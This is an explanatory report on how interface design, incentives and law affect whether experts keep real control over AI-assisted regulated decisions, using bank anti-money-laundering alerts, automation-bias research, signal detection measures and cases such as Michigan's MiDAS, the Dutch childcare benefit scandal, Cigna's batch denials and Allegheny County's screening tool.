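# Interface design that keeps experts in control of AI-assisted regulated decisions

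## What does it mean for an expert to be in control of an AI-assisted decision?

Many regulated decisions now involve artificial intelligence (AI) tools. Banks use them to search payments for signs of crime, hospitals to read scans, employers to sort applicants, auditors to find unusual entries in accounts, and public agencies to check benefit claims. In most of these settings, a qualified person still makes or approves the decision and is accountable for it. How much of the judgement that person actually exercises depends partly on what the interface shows, how it orders and words that information, and what it requires the user to do before a decision goes through.

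A *regulated decision* is one for which law or a supervisor sets the grounds, the procedure or the decision-maker. Examples include refusing a benefit and reporting a customer's payments as suspicious. A *compliance tool* is software that helps an organisation apply legal or regulatory rules to cases. The *expert*, or *reviewer*, is the qualified person who uses the tool's output and answers for the conclusion.

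### An alert at a bank

An analyst at a US bank opens an alert about a customer and sees a risk score, a suggested outcome ("escalate") and a drafted narrative explaining why the customer looks suspicious. She must decide whether the bank reports the customer to the government for suspected money laundering (disguising criminal proceeds).

She applies *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. A bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting laws, or that the transaction has no lawful purpose the bank can find after examining the facts. The bank has 30 days to file, or up to 60 if it has no suspect. It must keep the report and its supporting papers for five years and may not tell the customer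 about the report.

*Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual from the US bank supervisors' joint council (the FFIEC), describes the usual process. An alert prompts research into the customer, and then a person or committee with the authority to do so makes the final decision. Large banks split these steps between departments, while in a small bank one employee may do several. The analyst considered in this report both researches and decides. The FFIEC calls the decision to file a suspicious activity report "an inherently subjective judgment". It also tells examiners that the 30-day filing period does not start when software highlights a transaction, since a legitimate one, such as an inheritance or a house sale, can also look unusual. The alert is only a reason to review the activity, and the period starts when that review leads the bank to conclude that the activity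 is suspicious.

If she decides to report, the report is kept on file for five years. US regulators have clarified that no rule requires documentation of a decision not to report, according to JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports*, a legal news summary, but the FFIEC's older text advises banks to record their reasons whether or not they report.

Compliance tools produce several kinds of output. A *flag*, such as an alert, marks a case as meeting some condition. A *score* places the case on a scale, and a *rank* gives its position in the queue. A *recommendation* names an outcome. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a paper on using large language models (LLMs) in anti-money-laundering (AML) work, gives the analyst three outcomes to choose from: benign, keep monitoring, or escalate. A *draft* is text the expert can adopt as her own.

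Of all the forms of AI assistance, drafts make the most judgments on the expert's behalf. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reproduces two narratives that a language model wrote in a working system for finding money mules, people whose accounts carry criminal money for others. One narrative places the customer at the 99.44th percentile of risk, cites 97 counterparties and payments to nine countries in 180 days, and infers possible mule activity. An analyst can check the counts against the bank's records, but the counts don't establish mule activity, since the treasurer of an international sports club might produce similar ones. The other narrative treats both established accounts and a recently opened one as warning signs, reasoning that would fit a great many customers. Analysts confirmed both alerts and may well have been right, but the confirmations don't show whether they evaluated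 the payments themselves or only the model's description of them.

### Automation bias and reliance

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Concern about it grew out of process control and aviation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

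In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that people make with automated aids. They commit an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid failed to announce it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Skitka had 80 students perform simulated flight tasks and gave half of the students an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives.

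Blind trust does not explain this, because the students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They thought it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They also gave more correct responses overall than the unaided group (88.67 against 83.68). A tool can therefore raise total accuracy while making its own errors harder to catch, and any argument for keeping the expert in control must account for both effects.

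*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found automation bias in experts as well as novices. It also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent this bias, which is a good reason to look at the interface.

*Reliance* is what people do with an output. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. The students in Skitka's study illustrate the difference, since they underrated the aid but followed it anyway. *Overreliance* means accepting wrong outputs, and *underreliance* means rejecting right ones. Human-factors researchers, following Parasuraman and Riley, also call these misuse and disuse. Lee and See's example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. *Appropriate reliance* means following the tool when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. A high rate of agreement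 therefore proves little by itself. An analyst who accepts 95 of 100 recommendations is relying on the tool appropriately if the five she rejects are the five wrong ones.

### Four conditions of control

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a person needs to reduce the risks of an AI system they supervise.

One requirement is *epistemic access*, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation. The analyst needs to see the payments, know what data the score draws on, and know what she can do about a wrong score, but she need not understand the mathematics behind it. She also needs *causal power*, meaning that she can take some action that changes the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn against pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. A "close alert" button would also be a pseudo-option if a supervisor reopened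 every alert that she closed against the recommendation.

*Self-control*, in their sense, means that the expert can decide on a course of action and carry it out, which takes attention. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a nearly eventless display for more than about half an hour. She adds that a compulsory log is a poor remedy, because operators can copy down figures without taking them in. A compulsory comment box on an alert has the same weakness.

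Finally, the analyst must have *fitting intentions*, meaning that she has to want to do the job properly. A target for alerts closed per hour works against this intention. Accountability can too, although Sterz and colleagues otherwise expect it to help. If an override requires a written report, an expert who doubts that she can justify the override may let a wrong output stand.

According to Sterz and colleagues, knowledge, power and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. An analyst who lacks any of the three is therefore not morally responsible for the decisions she signs, regardless of her contract, though Sterz and colleagues do not offer this as a legal account. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an illusion of human control. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, since it varies with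 the setting.

Interface design can support some of these conditions more easily than others. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight. The five that concern the system's technical design affect knowledge and power, but not self-control or motive. This may slightly underestimate what design can do. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. A filter for choosing which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, though the tutors still doubted whether their corrections mattered because they could not see any effect. The study was small, but an analyst who never learns what happened to her reports is in much the same position.

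### In the loop and on the loop

An analyst's signature does not prove that she is in control of a decision, as Baum and Laux (2026) explain in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They define a human *in the loop* as someone whose contribution the process needs to reach any decision. A human *on the loop* is outside a process that reaches a decision by default, but can prevent, change or override that decision. A user is in the loop if the software acts only when she approves, but on the loop if it acts unless she objects within a set time, even if the two screens look almost identical.

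The analyst is in the loop for filing because no report leaves the bank without her. If the bank also lets the software close low-scoring alerts unless she stops it, she is on the loop for those alerts. A colleague who samples last month's closed alerts is also on the loop. This review comes too late to affect those decisions, but it can change how the system handles later ones.

A person who must click "approve" on every case but does so without judgement is not overseeing the process, even though it requires their approval. The EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. Baum and Laux argue that this takes preparation and a real capacity to intervene, and that a well-prepared person monitoring the system ("on the loop") may give more protection than someone who approves each decision perfunctorily ("in the loop"). The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight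 of automated decision-making* (2025) lists the belief that human supervision stops a decision from being automated among common flawed assumptions.

Often the only plausible overseer is the person already in the loop, who has to process the queue while keeping a critical distance from that work. Baum and Laux suggest adding independent review at another level of the organisation and designing the system to show when the expert's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

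They also ask whether the expert could have formed the same judgement without the system. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own reading of the case could have, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay could not. The analyst can be at either end of this scale with the same software, depending on what she reads. If she reads the payments before the narrative, she can compare the narrative with her own view. If she reads only the narrative, her view of the customer is based only on what the draft includes.

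### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, describes such a reviewer with two numbers. Each alert presents some amount of evidence. True cases, meaning those that meet the reporting standard whether or not the customer turns out to be guilty, present more evidence on average than other cases, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer reports every case whose evidence exceeds some cut-off. *Sensitivity* (d′) is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations, and measures how well she tells the groups apart. The *criterion* (c) is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages, and measures how much evidence she requires to report a case.

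Both follow from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of true cases that she reports, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of other cases that she reports:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z is the inverse normal function, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.80) is 0.84 and Z(0.20) is −0.84. A reviewer with H of 0.80 and F of 0.20 has d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.68 and c = 0. The table compares her with a second reviewer on 1,000 alerts, 100 of which are true cases.

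| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Criterion c | 0 | −0.43 |
| True cases reported (of 100) | 80 | 90 |
| Other customers reported (of 900) | 180 | 306 |

B discriminates as well as A but requires less evidence. This difference can barely show in their accuracy. If half the alerts were true cases, A would be right 80% of the time and B 78%. Benk and Miller (2026) use these two measures in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* to argue that a recommendation on the screen can lower the amount of evidence people require without changing their accuracy.

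Whether B's lower threshold is a fault depends on the stakes. B catches ten more true cases than A and reports 126 more customers needlessly, so B does better only if a missed case is more than 12.6 times as bad as a needless report. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule. Put in terms of alerts, the reviewer should report when the evidence is at least β* times as probable in a true case as in any other, where

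β* = [P(other) / P(true)] × [(value of a correct dismissal + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

When one case in ten is true, the first factor is 9. The second is a policy choice that a bank can make openly. If the criterion drops because the screen now opens with the word "escalate", it has changed without anyone deciding to change it.

The analyst's criterion should still move somewhat with the tool's recommendation. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models a reviewer with an automated aid. The reviewer's best strategy is to use a lower criterion when the aid signals and a higher one when it does not. Suppose the tool is as accurate as Reviewer A. If 80 of the 260 alerts it marks for escalation are true cases, the first factor falls from 9 to 2.25 for those alerts. Only 20 of the other 740 are true cases, so the factor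 rises to 36 for them. An analyst who ignored the recommendation would be discarding useful information. These figures assume, however, that the tool's evidence is separate from hers. If its score already reflects the 97 counterparties and she treats them as further evidence of guilt, she counts the same fact twice.

The bank cannot calculate the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) directly from its own files. The FFIEC notes that a bank has no duty to confirm the underlying crime, and the bank may never discover that an alert was wrongly closed. To estimate sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c), the bank needs cases whose correct answers it has established in advance.

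## How have reviewers lost control of decisions they still signed?

Organisations seldom learn how often their reviewers were wrong, because few reopen closed cases. Michigan's unemployment agency had to reopen cases after lawsuits over its fraud findings. Its figures allow a rough comparison between cases handled by software alone and cases handled by software and staff together.

### Michigan's fraud findings

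The agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' records and opened a fraud case when the two disagreed. According to the claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a 2019 federal appeal, MiDAS created some of these disagreements itself by spreading a worker's earnings evenly across each quarter. Suppose a worker earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the remaining seven. Averaged over 13 weeks, those wages would look like about $460 a week of hidden income while on benefits.

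MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain the grounds for suspicion. The questionnaire often went to an online account that the claimant had stopped checking. If no answer arrived within ten days, the system could find fraud by default. The claimant then owed the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their value, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

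*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports the results of the state's later review of 62,784 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. MiDAS made 40,195 of the findings without staff involvement, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff played some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong.

The error rate was about half as high when staff took part. Staff may not have caused the difference, because the agency did not assign cases at random and the ones that reached a person may have differed from the start. "Some part" could also mean anything from a real investigation to a click, and the percentages don't show what the employee saw or how long the review took. But the agency still made nearly 10,000 wrong accusations with an employee involved.

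These percentages are shares of the fraud findings, not false-alarm rates, and the difference matters when judging how bad 44% is. In the bank example, Reviewer A reported 260 customers, 180 of whom (69%) did not meet the reporting standard. A bank might accept that, because a report only passes information to the government. In Michigan, a fraud finding came with the penalty, so a reviewer with the same skill should have required far more evidence before making one.

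The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

### A score without reasons

From 2013 to 2020, the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to score each application for childcare benefit between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring applications went to an official for manual review. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official received no information about why the score was high.

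For part of that time, one of the reasons was nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model's inputs had included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and it judged this use of nationality discriminatory. An official who saw only a number could not object to this, but could have if "not a Dutch citizen" had been listed as a ground for suspicion.

A bare score is also very hard to disprove. If the official reads the file and finds it in order, she still doesn't know whether she has missed something the model detected. She naturally asks the parents for more documents, and once she expects fraud, any missing receipt can seem to confirm it. In the terms Sterz and colleagues use, she had the power to clear the family but lacked the epistemic access to do so with confidence.

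The wider scandal harmed tens of thousands of families. The tax authority stopped their benefits and demanded repayments they often could not afford. A parliamentary committee titled its December 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht*, or "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

The model does not account for all of this, because officials also selected families without it. A 2017 report by the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families whose benefits the authority had stopped because of suspicions about the childcare agency they used. Until 2019, the authority and the highest administrative court also read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole benefit, which made matters much worse. The findings about the model concern its inputs and the missing reasons. They include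 no error rate or time per case for the manual reviews, so we cannot tell from them how many families a better screen would have spared.

### Sixty thousand denials in a month

The best-documented example of reviewers' time per case comes from the US health insurer Cigna. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) obtained internal company records for their ProPublica and Capitol Forum investigation, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*.

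Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system checks whether the test or treatment on a claim is on the company's list of acceptable ones for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs the denial. The doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor, who added that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

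Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month, which would take 20 hours at that average speed.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, relatively cheap tests because the system can approve claims automatically when the codes match. It also said that a denial does not withhold care, because the review takes place after treatment. The patient can still be billed, however. Cigna described PxDx as simple sorting technology, not AI. That seems right, but it makes little difference to the doctor's position, since she is given a conclusion to sign whether it comes from a code mismatch or a machine-learning score.

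Nobody can assess a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors contributed no medical judgement of their own. Some of the denials were surely still correct, because the mismatch was real and a doctor who read the file would have reached the same answer. But few mistakes would have come back to the doctors through appeals. For one test that Cigna considered adding to the system, the company expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

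### Screeners who caught the errors

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better with a tool that also produced errors. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from the county's records on the family.

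For a time, a technical fault fed some wrong inputs into the calculation, so the screen showed some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score on the screen and the decision that staff made. Staff departed more often from the wrong scores, even though nothing in the display distinguished them from sound ones.

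They did so even when the interface and the rules favoured agreement. For the highest scores, the default was to investigate, and screening out the call required a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and co-authors found the same pattern for these scores. The staff's decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

The screeners managed this because they had evidence that did not come from the score. They had heard the caller's allegation, which the model did not use, and they could look up the family's history in the county's own systems. A screener who had just read about three earlier investigations could see that a score of 4 did not fit. The Dutch official had no way to connect the file to the score, and the Cigna doctors did not open their file.

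In the study by De-Arteaga and co-authors, a "wrong" score is one that differed from the score the model would have produced from correct inputs. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to a child's safety. The errors were also in the kind of information that staff could look up themselves. If the county's records had been wrong, the score and the screener's own reading of the history would both have been wrong in the same direction, and only the call could have revealed the error.

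A later study of the same tool gives some independent support. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the staff's decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The algorithm would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the screen-in rates for Black and white children, and the staff's decisions reduced it to 9 points. This shows that the staff were contributing their own judgment, though a smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions about each child.

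### How often do compliance teams skip the check?

All four organisations drew attention from journalists, courts or researchers, which most compliance departments never do. A 2026 survey gives some evidence of more ordinary practice, although its most quoted result is also its least reliable. *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026), an article in the trade publication Compliance Week, led with the finding that teams that skip checks on AI outputs are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine.

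The same finding appears in a benchmark report from Enhesa, a regulatory intelligence company. According to EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026), the sample was 273 senior decision makers in compliance, risk, legal, sustainability and workplace safety, all at multinationals with at least 5,000 employees. Among teams that never verify AI-generated regulatory guidance, 37% reported a fine, compared with 13% of teams that do.

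The survey cannot establish the causation implied by "results in" in that headline. In Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Links Unverified AI Guidance to Higher Regulatory Fines* (2026), 82% of teams that had entered sensitive material into personal or non-corporate AI tools reported at least one bad outcome from wrong or unverified AI output, compared with 9% of teams that had not. That gap is far larger than the one for verification, yet pasting a confidential document into a personal chatbot does not by itself make a regulatory filing incorrect. More plausibly, some organisations are careless in many ways, and they leak data, skip reviews, miss deadlines and pay fines. A new rule about checking AI outputs would then remove only part of the problem.

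Pressure could also produce the link. An understaffed team with too many deadlines will skip reviews and file late, whatever software it uses. Companies in heavily regulated industries may have both more reason to automate and more chances of being fined. The respondents themselves judged whether AI output had caused the trouble, so a manager who is candid about skipped reviews may also be more candid about fines.

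Some of the groups are probably small. Among teams that rarely or never skip expert review, 7% reported fines, compared with 27% of all other teams and 21% of the whole sample. These rates imply that the first group makes up about 30% of the sample, or some 80 teams, of which about six reported fines. A few more would noticeably raise the group's rate.

Enhesa also has a commercial interest in the answer. In slides from October 2025, it promoted its own AI compliance tools as a way to "amplify" human expertise, not replace it. A survey in which unchecked AI leads to fines supports that pitch. This is no reason to think the figures are false, but independent researchers would be more trustworthy on what caused the fines.

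Forty per cent of the survey's respondents said that their teams always or often act on AI guidance that no expert has reviewed. Asked why, 47% cited pressure to work quickly and efficiently, 42% said they trusted the tool to be accurate, and 34% cited an approaching regulatory deadline. Of these reasons, only trust in the tool has much to do with what it displays.

Many companies would not notice the problem in their own teams. Ethisphere, an ethics and compliance advisory company, found that 85% of organisations had a written AI policy, but only 32% monitored or audited how staff used AI tools and only 15% required documentation of AI-assisted work.

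### Interface, management and law

One way to separate these causes is to ask whether a better screen alone would have changed the outcome. It would not have changed Michigan's fully automated findings, because the agency had decided to make them without a reviewer.

If Cigna's software had made the doctors open every file and spend five minutes on it, the 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of nearly 80 full-time doctors for two months. Without that many doctors, the existing ones would probably have opened the files and not read them. The batch button made it easy to sign without reading, but the company chose the volume and staffing that made it necessary. The law also contributed, because many US states require a doctor to make medical denials, and such a rule can result in a doctor signing a denial without paying any attention to it.

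Showing reasons next to the score would have helped the Dutch official more. She would have had something to check, and the use of nationality might have come to light years earlier. But even a perfect display would have left the repayment rule in place, so a family could still have had to repay its whole benefit after she correctly found one small shortfall in a parent's paperwork.

Drafted text creates a problem that is more clearly one of interface design. The law firm WilmerHale argues in *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) that an employee who once wrote a statement from scratch now approves one that "already appears complete and credible", and that checking could become "a passive formality". The firm offers no measurement of this, but its argument fits the bank analyst's position. She has to look at the payments to write her own narrative about a customer,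 but she can approve a finished one without looking at them, as long as nothing in it looks odd.

Targets can remove reviewers' control even when the interface is excellent. Ross and Herman (2023) reported in the health news outlet STAT on naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, whose software predicts how long a patient will need to stay in rehabilitation. Managers set staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and employees who strayed from it risked discipline. UnitedHealth replied that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. Staff were formally free to depart from the prediction, but a target like this counts each departure against the employee, even one who knows the patient well.

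One-sided blame also shifts the best cut-off, β*, because the analyst's costs and benefits differ from those the bank would use to calculate it. Suppose the screen recommends "escalate". If she escalates and the customer is innocent, nobody complains, because she followed the tool, so her cost of a false alarm is zero. If she closes the alert and is right, nobody notices, so the value of a correct dismissal is also zero. If she closes it and is wrong, she has to explain herself. β* is proportional to the sum of that cost and that value, so it is zero whatever the other numbers are. The best strategy for her career is to escalate every alert that the tool marks for escalation, however weak the evidence. She may do this even if she understands the case perfectly and has no automation bias.

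Real incentives are rarely so extreme, and most professionals care about more than blame. Still, incentives mattered even in Allegheny County, where Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed staff for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. How far staff relied on the score depended on what they knew about the family, but also on organisational pressures and incentives around using the tool.

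The Allegheny screeners caught many of the faulty scores even though they worked with a default, a supervisor's veto and some pressure to agree, so it is hard to blame a loss of control on a default alone. The more important difference from the Dutch and Cigna reviewers is that the screeners had listened to the call and could read the history. For the bank analyst, the equivalent is the record of payments. Her employer decides whether she has time to read it, but the interface can determine whether she sees it before or after the word "escalate".

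## Should the tool show its recommendation, and when?

A bank can hide the tool's recommendation, such as "escalate", until the analyst has read the payments, or never show it. Experiments show fairly consistently that seeing a recommendation early sways people towards it, including professionals. Results on how to prevent this are much less consistent, because a design that protects people from bad advice usually makes them miss some good advice too.

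### Four ways to show one alert

Take the customer with 97 counterparties and payments to nine countries, and suppose that the tool's output is "escalate".

In a *recommendation-driven design*, the tool shows the analyst a conclusion to accept or reject. Usually, she opens the alert and sees "escalate", a score and some reasons, then reads the payments and accepts or overrides the recommendation. She starts reading with a conclusion in mind and can stop as soon as she finds enough to support it.

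The bank can instead have the analyst answer before she sees the recommendation. The screen opens on the payments and the customer's file, with no score. She chooses "benign", "keep monitoring" or "escalate", and the software locks her answer. It then shows the recommendation, and she keeps her answer or changes it.

Another option is to put the recommendation behind a button. The analyst can close an obvious case, such as a house sale, without pressing it, and press it for a second opinion on a hard one. But she can also press it before she reads anything, and probably will if her queue is long.

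A *hypothesis-driven design*, also called *evaluative AI*, shows evidence for and against possible conclusions without recommending one. An analyst reviewing a bank account might see two possible explanations: the holder is a money mule, or the holder is the treasurer of an international sports club. When she selects the treasurer explanation, the software lists equal payments at the start of each season as evidence for it, and a balance that drops to zero within a day of every deposit as evidence against it. She then examines the mule explanation in the same way and decides for herself.

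None of these designs completely hides the tool's assessment. The reviewer sees an alert only because software flagged the customer, so she always starts with some suspicion.

### Miller's argument for withholding the recommendation

Miller (2023) argues for the hypothesis-driven design in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* by comparing two imaginary friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision and the reasons for it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Only three of more than 100 people at one of Miller's talks preferred Bluster, but their preferences don't show which friend leads to better decisions.

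Miller has two complaints about Bluster. First, people find it hard to know how far to trust a recommendation, and they tend to fixate on it once they have it. Second, they lose control over which options get examined. If the analyst doubts "escalate", a conventional tool can show her why closing the alert would be wrong, but not the best case for closing it.

Miller's alternative follows research on how experts think. When they see something odd, they use intuition to suggest a few likely causes, then look for evidence that would rule some of them out. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Those who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. On this view, a good interface should leave room for the analyst's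 hunch that the customer is a mule and make the facts that don't fit it easy to find.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a tool using a measure called the weight of evidence. For any fact and any hypothesis,

weight = log [P(fact if the hypothesis is true) / P(fact if it is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If a balance that empties within a day is four times as common among mules as among other customers, its weight for "mule" is log 4, or about 1.39. If equal seasonal deposits are half as common among mules, their weight is log 0.5, or about −0.69. When the facts are independent, their weights add up, so these two total about 0.69, which means the combination is twice as probable for a mule as for another customer.

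If the screen shows that total, the analyst could follow it as readily as the word "escalate". Miller himself warns that showing a probability for each option may cause the same fixation as a recommendation.

Le and colleagues found that their design raised accuracy and reduced reliance compared with a recommendation-driven design and one that showed only an explanation. But participants rejected slightly more correct outputs than they did with recommendations.

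The tool still influences the decision through its choice of hypotheses. Miller describes a hypothetical skin-cancer tool that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three before the doctor starts. If the right one is not among the three, the doctor is less likely to think of it. Likewise, an alert screen that offers only criminal explanations strongly steers the analyst towards concluding that the activity is criminal.

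Miller thinks the design suits infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions at scale. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, makes much the same distinction, because weighing evidence takes more effort and many people prefer a simple answer. The bank's alerts involve high stakes and an accountable analyst, but they arrive all day. Miller's argument therefore fits the minority of alerts that get a full investigation better than it fits the first pass through the queue.

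### Benk and Miller's experiment

Benk and Miller tested the argument on 290 people in the UK. Each participant judged ten word puzzles with feedback as training, then ten without feedback as the test. For each puzzle, participants saw 16 words, some deliberately misleading, and decided whether a given theme was present. Benk and Miller had prepared the AI's outputs in advance with GPT-4, and 70% of them were right. They assigned each participant to one of five groups and measured sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c).

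| Group | What participants saw besides the puzzle | Criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | – |
| Recommendation | A yes-or-no answer | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | The answer, an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and exploration | The answer and a way to explore other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Hypothesis-driven | Evidence and uncertainty, but no answer | −0.09 (not significant) |

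Benk and Miller found no significant difference between the groups in accuracy or sensitivity. The criterion fell in every group that saw a recommendation, so participants in those groups needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Adding an explanation made the drop larger, and the drop remained when people could explore alternatives. The criterion also fell further between training and test in the groups that saw a recommendation alone or with an explanation. Benk and Miller detected no shift in the hypothesis-driven group, but that group averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for the group that saw only a recommendation.

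The experiment detected no shift in the criterion with the hypothesis-driven design, but it doesn't rule one out. The estimate is −0.09 with a standard error of 0.06, so the plausible range runs from about −0.21 to 0.03, which includes the −0.19 of the plain recommendation group. The hypothesis-driven design may leave the criterion unchanged or lower it nearly as much as a recommendation does.

It is also unclear whether the drop did any harm. In Benk and Miller's model, the criterion without AI is 1.16, far on the cautious side of neutral. If that estimate is right and we assume a sensitivity of 1, people working alone would recognise only about 25 of every 100 themes that were present, and would wrongly report about 5 of every 100 that were absent. With a recommendation and explanation, the figures would be 37 and 9. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and half the puzzles contain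 the theme, people given the recommendation and explanation would do better, judging about 64% of puzzles correctly against 60% for those working alone. An experiment of this size could easily miss a difference that small.

The same shift would be harder to justify at the bank, where only one alert in ten is a true case. Among 1,000 alerts, the bank would catch 12 more true cases and needlessly report about 40 more customers. That is worthwhile only if missing a true case is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a needless report.

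It is also unclear whether people's judgment of the words changed. If people working alone seldom say "present" and the tool says it more often, anyone who sometimes copies the tool will say it more often too. Their measured criterion then falls even if they judge the words as strictly as before. Some copying is sensible when the tool is right 70% of the time, particularly after people have seen this in ten rounds of feedback. Relying on decent advice would produce the same numbers as a hidden bias in how people weigh evidence, which is how Benk and Miller describe the result.

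Their most striking claim is that expertise gives no protection. By "expertise" they mean lay participants' knowledge of the task, a limit they acknowledge by calling for studies with experts. The participants' jobs also didn't depend on their answers. People who knew more had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not predict their criterion. This doesn't show whether a recommendation influenced knowledgeable people as much as everyone else.

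The extra time people take without a recommendation deserves more attention than it gets. At those speeds, a team that could clear 100 puzzles with recommendations would clear about 60 without them, though the ratio may well be different for bank alerts. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for investigating computer-security alerts, a job quite like the bank analyst's. It suggests which data to look at and shows evidence for and against each type of attack without naming one. Thirteen non-experts were 21.1% more accurate with its one-off suggestions and 24% faster than without the assistant. The study didn't compare it with a tool that gives a recommendation, and much of the time saved presumably came from not having to hunt for the right data. Still, working without a recommendation need not be slow if the tool finds the relevant data.

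Nearly all the experimental support for this design comes from people who helped develop it. Miller is an author of two of these experiments, and Singh worked on one of them before leading a third. Independent tests would help, preferably with people who do this work professionally.

### Do professionals follow wrong recommendations?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each in a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. It was right for the first ten, which let the readers come to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

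| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers were misled less often, but they still read only 45.5% of those mammograms correctly. That figure is rough because the group had only five readers, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher.

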